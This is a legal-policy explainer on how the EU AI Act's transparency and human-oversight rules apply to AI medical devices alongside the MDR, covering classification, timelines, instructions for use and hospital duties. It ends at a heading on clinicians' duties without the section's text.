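# Human oversight and transparency requirements for AI medical devices under the EU AI Act

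## Which AI medical devices are covered, and from when?

An AI medical device is a medical device that is, or contains, an AI system, such as software that marks suspected fractures on an X-ray or an insulin pump that learns a patient's glucose pattern. Both medical device law and the AI Act apply to these products in the European Union. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) of 2017 sets safety and performance rules for medical devices, and the IVDR does the same for laboratory tests. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply only to "high-risk AI systems", which include a large share of AI medical devices.

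Two of those requirements deal with the people who use the system. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make the system transparent enough, and its instructions for use informative enough, for a hospital to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively in use, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Both requirements are based on the assumption that a clinician with the right information and controls will notice when the AI is wrong. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

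The main guide to how the laws apply together is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the European Commission (2025) announced on 19 June 2025. The group endorsed it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the equivalent body under the AI Act, and both include representatives of all member states. The document is not binding or an official Commission position, and only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. But the two bodies wrote it for notified bodies and national authorities as well as manufacturers, so a manufacturer that reads the law differently can expect questions.

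Much of the confusion between the two laws comes from their vocabulary. The company that places a device on the market is the "manufacturer" in the MDR and the "provider" in the AI Act, and the Medical Device Coordination Group treats the two as the same. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, usually the hospital or practice. In the MDR, a "user" is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. A radiologist employed by a hospital is therefore a user, while the hospital is the deployer. A doctor who runs a practice alone is both, and a patient using an app at home is only a user. Notified bodies are the independent organisations that check higher-risk devices before a manufacturer may sell them in the EU.

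### The high-risk test

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, and a device must meet both. The AI system must itself be a medical device, or else a safety component of one. And the device must need a conformity assessment by a notified body under the MDR or IVDR. For software sold as a device in its own right the first condition is met automatically, so everything turns on the notified body, and that depends on the device's risk class. The coordination group works through the classes in a table that it calls non-exhaustive:

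| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose under MDR Annex XVI | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
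| IVDR class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use | No | No |

Under Rule 11 of the MDR's Annex VIII, software belongs at least in class IIa if clinicians use its information to make diagnostic or treatment decisions, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A device's MDR class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, so nearly every AI tool that advises a doctor on a particular patient is high-risk. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

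Where the AI is only one part of a larger device, the first condition depends on whether that part is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of this term in July 2026. An AI function that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends no longer counts. For example, a function that learns how an operator likes to arrange a scanner's screen would probably fall outside the definition. But if a function's failure would endanger health or safety, it is a safety component whatever its purpose. This limit may matter more than the exclusion in hospitals, where a delayed or misplaced result can hurt someone. The coordination group wrote its answers a year before this change, so its comments on safety components need to be read alongside the new definition.

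Devices that fail the test are still subject to the AI Act's bans on certain AI practices (Article 5) and its separate transparency duties (Article 50), which apply whatever the device's class. They can also be high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes triaging emergency patients. A triage tool could therefore be high-risk even if no notified body assesses it.

The exemption for in-house devices is the oddest result of the test. Under certain conditions, Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make devices for its own use without a notified body. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore apply to a sepsis-prediction program that a hospital buys, but not to an equivalent one that its own data scientists build. Doctors run the same risk of trusting a wrong prediction in either case. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 11 June 2025 that the guidance, a question-and-answer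 document, had gained a last-minute promise of further guidance on the requirements for in-house devices that use AI, which suggests that the difficulty had been noticed. MLex also noted complaints from industry that the document left key points of tension between the laws unclear.

### The dates, and devices already on the market

Articles 13 and 14 are law, but manufacturers of medical devices do not have to comply with them yet. The original AI Act would have applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The *Official Journal of the European Union* (2026) published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The postponement also covers hospitals' duties as deployers, because those duties are in the same chapter of the Act. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December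 2027, to uses listed in Annex III. On a plain reading, an emergency triage tool that is high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III would have to meet the earlier date.

The European Parliament and Council gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell manufacturers in detail how to comply were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise manufacturers. Neither reason concerns the merits of human oversight or transparency.

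Manufacturers and hospitals already have a related duty under Article 4 of the AI Act, which has required them since February 2025 to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge staff need to work with AI sensibly. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support its development. The amended article expressly does not require organisations to guarantee any specific level in any individual.

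Many devices will reach the market before August 2028. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly from that date on. The Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that this exemption applies to the type and model of a system, so it also covers copies sold later. For example, a company that lawfully sells its first licence for a lung-nodule detector in June 2028 may sell the same detector to new hospitals in 2029 and 2031 without meeting Articles 13 and 14 or obtaining a new certificate, as long as the design stays the same.

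The value of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, and the text is not quite consistent. The article refers to "significant changes" in design. One sentence in the recital makes the exemption last as long as the design "remains unchanged", but a later one again ends it when there is a significant change. A manufacturer who retrains a model on new scans every few months has arguably changed the design, but perhaps not significantly. If authorities are lenient, a clinician in 2031 may well work with one tool that comes with the AI Act's information and controls and another that does not. Manufacturers have a reason to put off improvements if authorities are strict.

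Manufacturers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the system's design changes. Article 111(2) does not define a public authority, so in countries where most hospitals are public, the number of older devices covered could depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

The Digital Omnibus also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The Commission may do so only where a product law such as the MDR gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the necessary delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either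 can extend the period by another three. If both stages take the maximum time, manufacturers will not know until February 2028 which requirements they must meet, six months before those requirements start to apply.

It will be easier to show that the MDR offers equal protection for some requirements than for others. The MDR already has detailed rules on instructions for use, which overlap with Article 13. The case looks harder for human oversight, since the Medical Device Coordination Group states that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems. The Commission's power to limit requirements does not extend to Article 26, which contains most of the hospital's duties as deployer.

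### Section A or Section B

These adjustments reflect a larger dispute over whether Articles 13 and 14 should apply directly to medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A currently includes the MDR and IVDR, and high-risk products under this section must meet all of the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B, such as aircraft, from nearly all of the Act. Only the high-risk test, an article on testing in real conditions, the closing provisions and, in some cases, the rules on supervised test environments still apply to them. Requirements equivalent to Articles 13 and 14 then have to be added to the product law separately, usually through Commission acts.

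On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act (COM(2025) 1023, listed in European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would mainly reform the MDR and IVDR to reduce the burden of both laws, with the change to Annex I attached as an amendment. The European Platform for Rehabilitation's summary, *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*, describes the aim for AI as uniform and coherent rules for devices that incorporate it.

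Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council were negotiating Annex I as part of a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Mondaq's legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected to close a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it. The compromise they reached in May left medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery to Section B. Parliament approved it on 16 June in the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The published text deletes only the machinery entry from Section A, and its new list of codes for notified bodies still has entries for the two device laws.

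That settled the Digital Omnibus but left the December proposal pending. In July, *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (International Diabetes Federation, 2026) reported that talks were moving fast. Oliver Schenk, who steers the bill through Parliament's health committee (SANT), had published his draft report, and member states were examining the proposal in the Council. The committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its complaint suggests that the committee has kept some form of exemption in the text.

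The argument for Section B is that it would reduce duplication. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, objects that companies would have to go through overlapping procedures for the same product. Under the MDR, a device maker must already have a quality management system, a risk management process and a technical file, all of which a notified body inspects. The AI Act requires each of these again with AI-specific content, and notified bodies need a further designation to check it. Support for simplification extends beyond the companies that would save money. Speakers at a Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) conference in Barcelona in November 2026 also wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, though they cautioned against overreliance on the technology, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

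Manufacturers can already avoid much of the duplication. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets them include the AI-specific tests and documents in their MDR files, and the coordination group strongly encourages them to do so. One technical file serves both laws, and one quality management system can. The Digital Omnibus added a single application for notified bodies that seek designation under both laws, wherever the product law provides for one. Manufacturers must still meet two sets of requirements, with two sets of standards and possibly two authorities that interpret them differently. Integration also doesn't create more notified bodies. Recital 18 lets those already designated under the product laws assess AI systems for 18 months from July 2026, but this power ends in January 2028, about half a year before the requirements begin to apply.

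Opponents of the move worry more about what would replace the AI Act's requirements than about paperwork. Health Action International, a non-profit health policy campaign group, objects that the safeguards would depend on acts the Commission has yet to adopt. The objection has force because the existing Section B laws show how much such acts can vary. For machinery, the legislators ordered the Commission to write requirements into the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission need only take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it makes rules. If the move followed the machinery model and the Commission met its deadline, patients would lose little of the protection that manufacturers' obligations provide. If it followed the aviation model, the effect on Article 14 would be impossible to predict.

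Even under the machinery model, hospitals would lose their AI Act duties as deployers unless the legislators wrote replacements. The provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law are addressed to manufacturers and do not include Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. The MDR is an awkward place for replacements because it is a law about products.

Both camps have an interest in the outcome. MedTech Europe represents the companies that bear the cost of compliance, and several TÜV companies are notified bodies that earn fees from the checks their association defends. The committee's vote changes nothing yet, because under the ordinary legislative procedure Parliament and the Council must agree on an identical text before any device leaves Section A. If they have not agreed by 2 August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 will start to apply directly to medical devices, subject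 to any limits the Commission has set under Article 2(13).

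## What must the manufacturer tell clinicians?

Strictly speaking, Article 13 requires the manufacturer to inform the deployer, such as a hospital, rather than individual clinicians. The hospital then has to pass the information to the radiologist who reads the scan. The MDR's rules on instructions, by contrast, are written with the user in mind.

Paragraph 1 of the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This applies to the product as well as its paperwork, so a detector that put an unlabelled number next to each scan would probably breach it, however good the manual. Transparency is sufficient if it lets the manufacturer and the deployer meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets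 out the hospital's obligations, which include following the instructions and using them to monitor the system. To notice a drop in a detector's accuracy, for example, the hospital needs to know how accurate the detector was supposed to be.

Paragraph 2 requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. If a device has many limitations, it is hard to make the instructions both concise and complete. *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommends giving examples of the system's limitations and of the uses that the manufacturer intends or rules out.

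### What the instructions must contain

Paragraph 3 sets the minimum content, which starts with the manufacturer's contact details and the device's intended purpose. Under the Act's definition, the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. If a manufacturer intends a lung-nodule detector for patients with symptoms, a hospital that screens healthy smokers with it is using it outside its intended purpose, and the accuracy figures may no longer hold.

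The instructions must then state the levels of accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors and faults) and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested and the hospital can expect, along with the metrics. They must also list any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels, such as an older type of scanner. Article 15(3) repeats the duty to declare accuracy. Neither article prescribes a metric or a numerical minimum, so the manufacturer has some freedom to choose the figures that look best.

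The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a manufacturer may sell a detector as a second check after the radiologist's own reading. Some radiologists will predictably look at the detector's marks first, or look only at those, so the instructions should address those risks.

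Four further items carry a qualification:

- "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output;
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific persons or groups;
- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data;
- "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

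A clinician would most want these items when deciding whether to believe an output about one patient. The qualifications don't make them optional, because whether an item is applicable depends on the device, not on the manufacturer's preference. But the manufacturer first judges what is applicable, and a notified body may never review that judgement for a particular device. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so for class IIa and IIb devices notified bodies examine the technical documentation of representative products only.

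Whether a manufacturer must disclose performance by group can depend on whether disclosure is appropriate. Suppose a fracture detector finds 70% of fractures in very old patients, who make up a fifth of all patients, and 95% in everyone else. If fractures are equally common in both groups, the overall figure is 90%, and a geriatric ward that relies on it will miss far more fractures than it expects. A manufacturer who knows this could hardly argue that disclosure is inappropriate. A manufacturer who never tested the older group separately has no figure to disclose, but could at least state that in the instructions. The coordination group expects manufacturers to collect data in a way that helps identify subgroups in which a model may underperform.

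The "or" makes the wording on data even weaker. A manufacturer could arguably specify the image format and resolution that the software needs without saying whose scans it was trained on.

The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance, such as retraining within fixed limits. They must describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. This requirement has no qualification, so a manufacturer that builds in such measures must describe them. The instructions must also cover computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates. Where relevant, they must explain how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the logs, which are the system's automatic records of its operation.

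### Reading an alarm correctly

Accuracy figures alone are not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. A detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, so it wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. A hospital uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. The detector flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

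Another hospital uses the same detector on 10,000 patients whom doctors have referred because of symptoms, and 20% of them have the disease. Now there are 1,800 true alarms and 800 false ones, so 69% of alarms are right. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, also affects how reliably the absence of an alarm indicates that a patient is healthy. In the first hospital, the detector misses 10 patients among the 8,920 for whom it raises no alarm, about one in 900. In the second, it misses 200 among 7,400, or one in 37. A clinician who moves from the first hospital to the second should therefore trust an alarm more and the absence of one less, even though the software and its declared accuracy are the same.

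To interpret an alarm correctly, the clinician needs the device's sensitivity and specificity at the alarm threshold in use, and a realistic estimate of prevalence among the hospital's own patients. The manufacturer cannot know the prevalence at every hospital, but it can state the prevalence in its test data and include a table showing what share of alarms will be correct at prevalences of 1%, 5% and 20%. It should also describe the test patients, because sensitivity and specificity can change when the disease is milder or the hospital's patients differ from those tested.

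Article 13 does not expressly require the instructions to explain the effect of prevalence. A manufacturer that declares "90% sensitivity, 90% specificity" has stated a level of accuracy and its metrics. It could argue that prevalence is not a circumstance affecting accuracy, because neither figure depends on it in the calculation. That argument fails if the manufacturer advertises the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on prevalence. The argument is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, because a hospital that cannot tell whether an alarm is 8% or 69% likely to be right cannot interpret the output. The better reading is therefore that the instructions must explain the effect of prevalence.

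### Does the law require explanations of single outputs?

A clinician may also want to know why the detector marked this particular scan. The coordination group's answers to questions 14 to 16 suggest that the manufacturer's duty is broad. In its answer to question 14, the group describes transparency as an essential requirement that conformity assessment must verify. Its answer to question 15 makes manufacturers responsible for giving deployers an understanding of the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour", including through interpretation tools and user interfaces. Under its answer to question 16, deployers must be able to understand how the system functions and reaches its outputs, so that people can be held accountable for decisions.

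Only part of this has a firm basis in Article 13. The instructions must cover limitations, and the items on accuracy and risk cover much of what one would call behaviour, but the article doesn't mention "logic". It requires that deployers can interpret an output and use it appropriately, which people can do with many tools whose inner workings they don't understand. A doctor who knows that about 70% of patients with a sepsis score of 0.7 develop sepsis can interpret that score without knowing how the model weighed the patient's temperature.

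The item on explanation also applies only to devices that can help explain their output. If a detector can show a heat map of the image regions that influenced its output, the manufacturer must describe that capability. Article 13 does not require manufacturers to add such a feature, so it contains no general duty to explain individual outputs.

The coordination group's position is closer to recital 72, which says deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A notified body could still rely on the guidance to ask a manufacturer for more, and for some devices paragraph 1 may itself require an explanation. For example, if software recommends stopping a drug without indicating whether the reason is an interaction, an allergy or kidney function, the clinician has little to interpret.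 Whether explanations reduce over-reliance is a separate, empirical question.

### How the MDR's rules compare

Manufacturers already write instructions for use under section 23 of the MDR's Annex I, Chapter III. The two sets of requirements overlap a good deal:

| Subject | MDR, section 23 | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Intended user | Deployer |
| Purpose | Purpose, indications, contra-indications, patient groups, intended users | Intended purpose |
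| Performance | Performance characteristics; claimed accuracy if the device measures something | Tested and expected accuracy with metrics, robustness, cybersecurity, and what may affect them |
| Patient groups | Target groups | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate |
| Risks | Residual risks, side effects, warnings | Also risks to fundamental rights and from foreseeable misuse |
| Data and outputs | Specifications the user needs for proper use | Input or training data, when appropriate; help with interpretation, where applicable |
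| Changes | Date and version of the instructions; precautions if performance changes | Changes planned in advance, if any |
| People | Special training or qualifications | Human oversight measures |
| Upkeep | Maintenance, calibration, minimum hardware, network and IT security | Also expected lifetime, updates and, where relevant, logs |
| Exemption | Class I and IIa devices that are safe to use without instructions | None |

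The MDR requires more detailed medical information, especially on who should and should not be treated. Article 13 of the AI Act adds most on performance. The MDR requires a manufacturer to state a detector's "performance characteristics", but section 23 does not specify what these are for software that classifies images. If the Commission uses its new power to limit overlapping requirements, it will find clear MDR equivalents for Article 13's requirements on intended purpose and maintenance, but not for those on planned changes or performance by group.

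The MDR requires instructions in terms that the intended user readily understands, while Recital 72 of the AI Act refers to the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers, which in a hospital could mean the purchasing and IT departments. A document that satisfies both has to be useful to a committee comparing products and to a junior doctor on a night shift. When a patient uses an app at home for private purposes, there may be no deployer. The patient then depends on the MDR for instructions, even if the app is a high-risk AI system.

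The exemption has limited practical effect. Ordinary class I devices are not high-risk, so Article 13 does not apply to them. Class IIa devices that contain high-risk AI will need instructions from August 2028, even if the MDR would not have required them. Few manufacturers of diagnostic AI could plausibly claim that their product is safe to use without instructions.

The AI Act and the MDR should not conflict over the format of instructions. Article 13 of the AI Act allows "an appropriate digital format or otherwise". The MDR's rules on electronic instructions, in Implementing Regulation 2021/2226, used to cover only certain devices. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1234* (2025) extended them to all MDR devices for professional users, after a 2024 survey found that healthcare professionals clearly preferred electronic instructions to paper. Manufacturers must still provide paper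 instructions for lay people if it is reasonably foreseeable that they will also use the device. Professionals can request a free paper copy too, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Electronic instructions suit AI software that changes with updates, provided that the manufacturer revises the accuracy figures along with the software. Manufacturers must keep older versions available on request, so a hospital investigating an error can check what its staff could have known at the time.

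A manufacturer does not have to write two manuals, because the option to integrate documents under Article 8(2) also covers the instructions. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. That documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, and clinicians do not normally see it. The Commission should publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on using Article 8(2), according to recital 37 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

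### How much manufacturers disclose now

Evidence on current practice comes mostly from radiology. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro, Malpani and colleagues searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU device database for information on 14 class IIb products with a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product conforms with EU law. They scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing and limits. The median score was 29.1% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Training data and limitations on deployment were among the main gaps.

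The sample is small, and the researchers looked at public documents, so hospitals may receive more information from the manufacturer after buying a product. But the gaps still make it harder for a hospital to compare products before it buys. They are also hard to reconcile with the MDR, which already requires manufacturers with a website to keep safety and performance information relevant to users on it, although Article 13 adds no duty to publish.

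*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos, Houben and colleagues, 2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 CE-marked products, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. A paper can't replace the manufacturer's instructions because it may describe an earlier version of the software or a different kind of patient. The European Society of Radiology wants model cards, short standardised summaries that would make such details easier to compare.

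### What patients are entitled to know

The coordination group writes that the AI Act's transparency and oversight requirements reinforce the need to inform "affected persons" as well as deployers. Article 13 contains no duty towards patients, and the provisions that do create one mostly don't cover medical devices. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk AI system is helping to make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has the same limit. Both provisions could therefore apply when a hospital uses AI to triage emergency patients, but not when it uses AI to detect fractures on X-rays.

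Article 50 has applied to medical devices since 2 August 2026. Manufacturers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This covers a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, but not a detector that only the radiologist sees. The European Commission explains that deployers must also inform people exposed to emotion recognition, so a clinic would have to tell patients if it used software to infer their emotions from their faces.

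Data protection law gives patients a separate right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this right follows from Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation and takes precedence over Article 86 of the AI Act. It concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it usually won't apply when a doctor makes the final decision. However, in a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the body that receives it relies heavily on it. A patient might argue that medical software's output is also an automated decision if the doctor routinely follows it.

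Otherwise, patients get information through their clinicians. Where relevant, the MDR requires the instructions to give the user enough information to brief the patient on warnings, precautions and limitations of use. National informed-consent rules may require the doctor to say more. If the instructions omit that a detector works less well for very old patients, the doctor may not know to tell them.

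## What must human oversight consist of, and who provides it?

A clinician who knows a device's limits also needs the means to act on that knowledge, and Article 14 requires manufacturers to provide those means, including through the system's interface. The European Commission's *Article 14* defines the aim of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It emphasises risks that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on doctors' caution to make up for poor training data.

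Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. If software measures a tumour on a scan the radiologist is already reading, letting the radiologist correct the measurement may be enough. Software that adjusts a ventilator overnight needs limits, alarms and someone on the ward who can take over. The same tool for detecting brain haemorrhages needs more safeguards in a small hospital where a junior doctor reads scans alone at night than in one with a radiologist on duty.

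Under paragraph 3, the manufacturer can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, a mammography system could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. The manufacturer could instead tell hospitals to organise the reading that way, which costs the manufacturer less but depends on every hospital enforcing the rule. Before sale, the manufacturer must still identify any measures it leaves to hospitals, and these must be appropriate for hospitals to implement. A requirement that two consultants check every scan would probably not qualify if most hospitals lack the staff.

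### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. A radiologist notices that a fracture detector has flagged nothing all morning in a busy emergency department, and suspects a fault.
- Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. A dermatologist who has agreed with the software about the last 200 moles knows that she may look less carefully at the next one.
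- Interpret the output correctly. A radiologist knows that the coloured area on a heat map shows what influenced the result, not the outline of a tumour.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. After triage software has moved a head scan to the bottom of the worklist, a radiologist moves it back to the top.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. A nurse stops the software that is adjusting a ventilator, and the ventilator carries on at the last settings a doctor chose.

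To override an AI device's output or stop the device, a person needs enough time as well as the right controls. A pharmacist can consider a drug alert for a minute before dismissing it, but a nurse may have only seconds to take over a ventilator. If the alarm comes too late for the nurse to act, the stop button does not provide effective oversight.

Unlike the other elements of oversight, awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, which a manufacturer cannot build into a device. A printed warning might satisfy the wording of the article, but designing the interface so that accepting a result takes as much thought as rejecting it seems closer to the article's aim. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes the split of responsibility for this bias between manufacturers and deployers as asymmetric.

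### How the MDR deals with the same dangers

The MDR has no explicit oversight duty, but three sections of its Annex I impose some similar requirements. Section 5, on use error, requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a device's ergonomics and environment of use, and to consider users' knowledge, experience and training. It is meant to prevent mistakes such as confusing "no finding" with "not analysed" because a detector displays both in the same grey type.

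Section 17 requires software to give repeatable, reliable results in line with its intended use, and manufacturers to limit the harm from a single fault. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (software as a medical device), find that section 17(1) could imply an ability to override the software but, unlike the AI Act, does not define oversight duties. The rule on faults also does not cover the typical AI error, which can occur when the software is working as designed, as when a detector with 90% sensitivity overlooks one cancer in ten.

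Section 4 puts risk controls in order of priority. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design, then take protective measures such as alarms against the risks that remain, and finally provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. For example, if a detector becomes unreliable on blurred images, the manufacturer should make it reject them if possible. If that would exclude too many patients, the detector should at least flag the poor image quality on screen. A warning to clinicians in the manual has the lowest priority.

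In its answer to question 19, the Medical Device Coordination Group writes that human oversight can be understood as a risk management measure subject to this order. Article 14(3) alone does not rank built-in measures above those left to the hospital, but when it is read with section 4, a manufacturer has little room to rely on the instruction "the clinician must verify all results" if a safer design was feasible. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, sets a similar order.

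In its answer to question 18, the group calls for a system that responds to its human operator and has built-in constraints it cannot override. Under question 19, however, it warns that a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. For instance, abruptly stopping a robot halfway through joining an artery could leave the patient bleeding.

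This does not contradict Article 14, under which the system must halt in a safe state and overseers need only the abilities that are appropriate. But the manufacturer still has a hard judgement to make, because a lock blocks surgeons' corrections of the robot's errors as well as their mistaken interventions. It makes the operation safer only if the mistaken interventions would cause more harm than the robot errors that surgeons would have stopped. The coordination group expects the manufacturer to address this in its risk assessment, which should therefore estimate both harms.

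### Can a test show that oversight works?

Manufacturers already test how people use their devices. According to the coordination group's answer to question 17, the MDR requires them to apply usability engineering, and all three regulations require them to document it. The international standard is IEC 62366-1. The manufacturer first describes the intended users, patients and surroundings, then identifies foreseeable use errors and the harm they could cause. It tests early versions of the interface with users and improves the design (formative evaluation). Finally, it asks representative users to work through the hazardous scenarios with the finished interface, and investigates the cause of any errors (summative evaluation).

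The standard defines use error to include a failure to act that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. This plausibly covers a radiologist who signs off a scan on which the AI missed a fracture. A manufacturer could therefore treat situations where the clinician must notice an AI error as hazardous scenarios and test them.

To test oversight, the manufacturer would have to mix wrong outputs with correct ones, impose realistic time pressure and count how many errors the participants catch. A test that only requires them to find the override button would show only that the button is easy to find. The manufacturer should also have comparable clinicians read the same cases without AI, because some fractures are hard for anyone to see.

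Sample size is a problem because usability tests are often small. If 15 radiologists each meet one wrong output and all of them catch it, the true share of missed errors could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If wrong outputs appeared at a more realistic rate of one in every 50 cases, the radiologists would have to read 750 cases between them to produce those 15 observations. People who know they are being tested may also be unusually alert. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more generally that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement such as effective oversight.

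### What the hospital must do

Article 14 ensures that oversight is possible, and Article 26 requires the hospital to organise it. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a radiographer who sees that the AI has analysed the wrong knee but is not allowed to withhold the result has the competence to oversee the system but lacks the authority. As long as it meets these requirements, the hospital is free to organise its staff and resources as it chooses.

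Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, to the manufacturer first. Where the hospital controls the input data, for example through its scanner settings, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Before using the system, it must inform the affected staff and their representatives.

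The hospital must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For cancer detection, the appropriate period is probably years. *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement by the European Society of Radiology, points out that the harm from a missed lesion may appear only much later (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli et al., 2025). By then, a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months could not reconstruct what the system showed the radiologist.

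Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, illustrate these duties with a hypothetical system that recommends breast cancer treatments to a tumour board, the group of specialists who decide on a patient's care. Before launch, the hospital runs 100 of its own past cases through the system, a step they class as good practice rather than a legal duty. Staff train on test cases that include known failures. Whenever the AI's recommendation differs from the doctors' initial consensus, the board must discuss its reasoning. The hospital logs overrides, and a named clinical lead can switch off the recommendations immediately while leaving patient data on display.

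The rule on disagreement is sensible, but it works only if doctors form their view before they see the recommendation. Many hospitals are not yet ready to run such a protocol. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

### Does the individual clinician have a duty?

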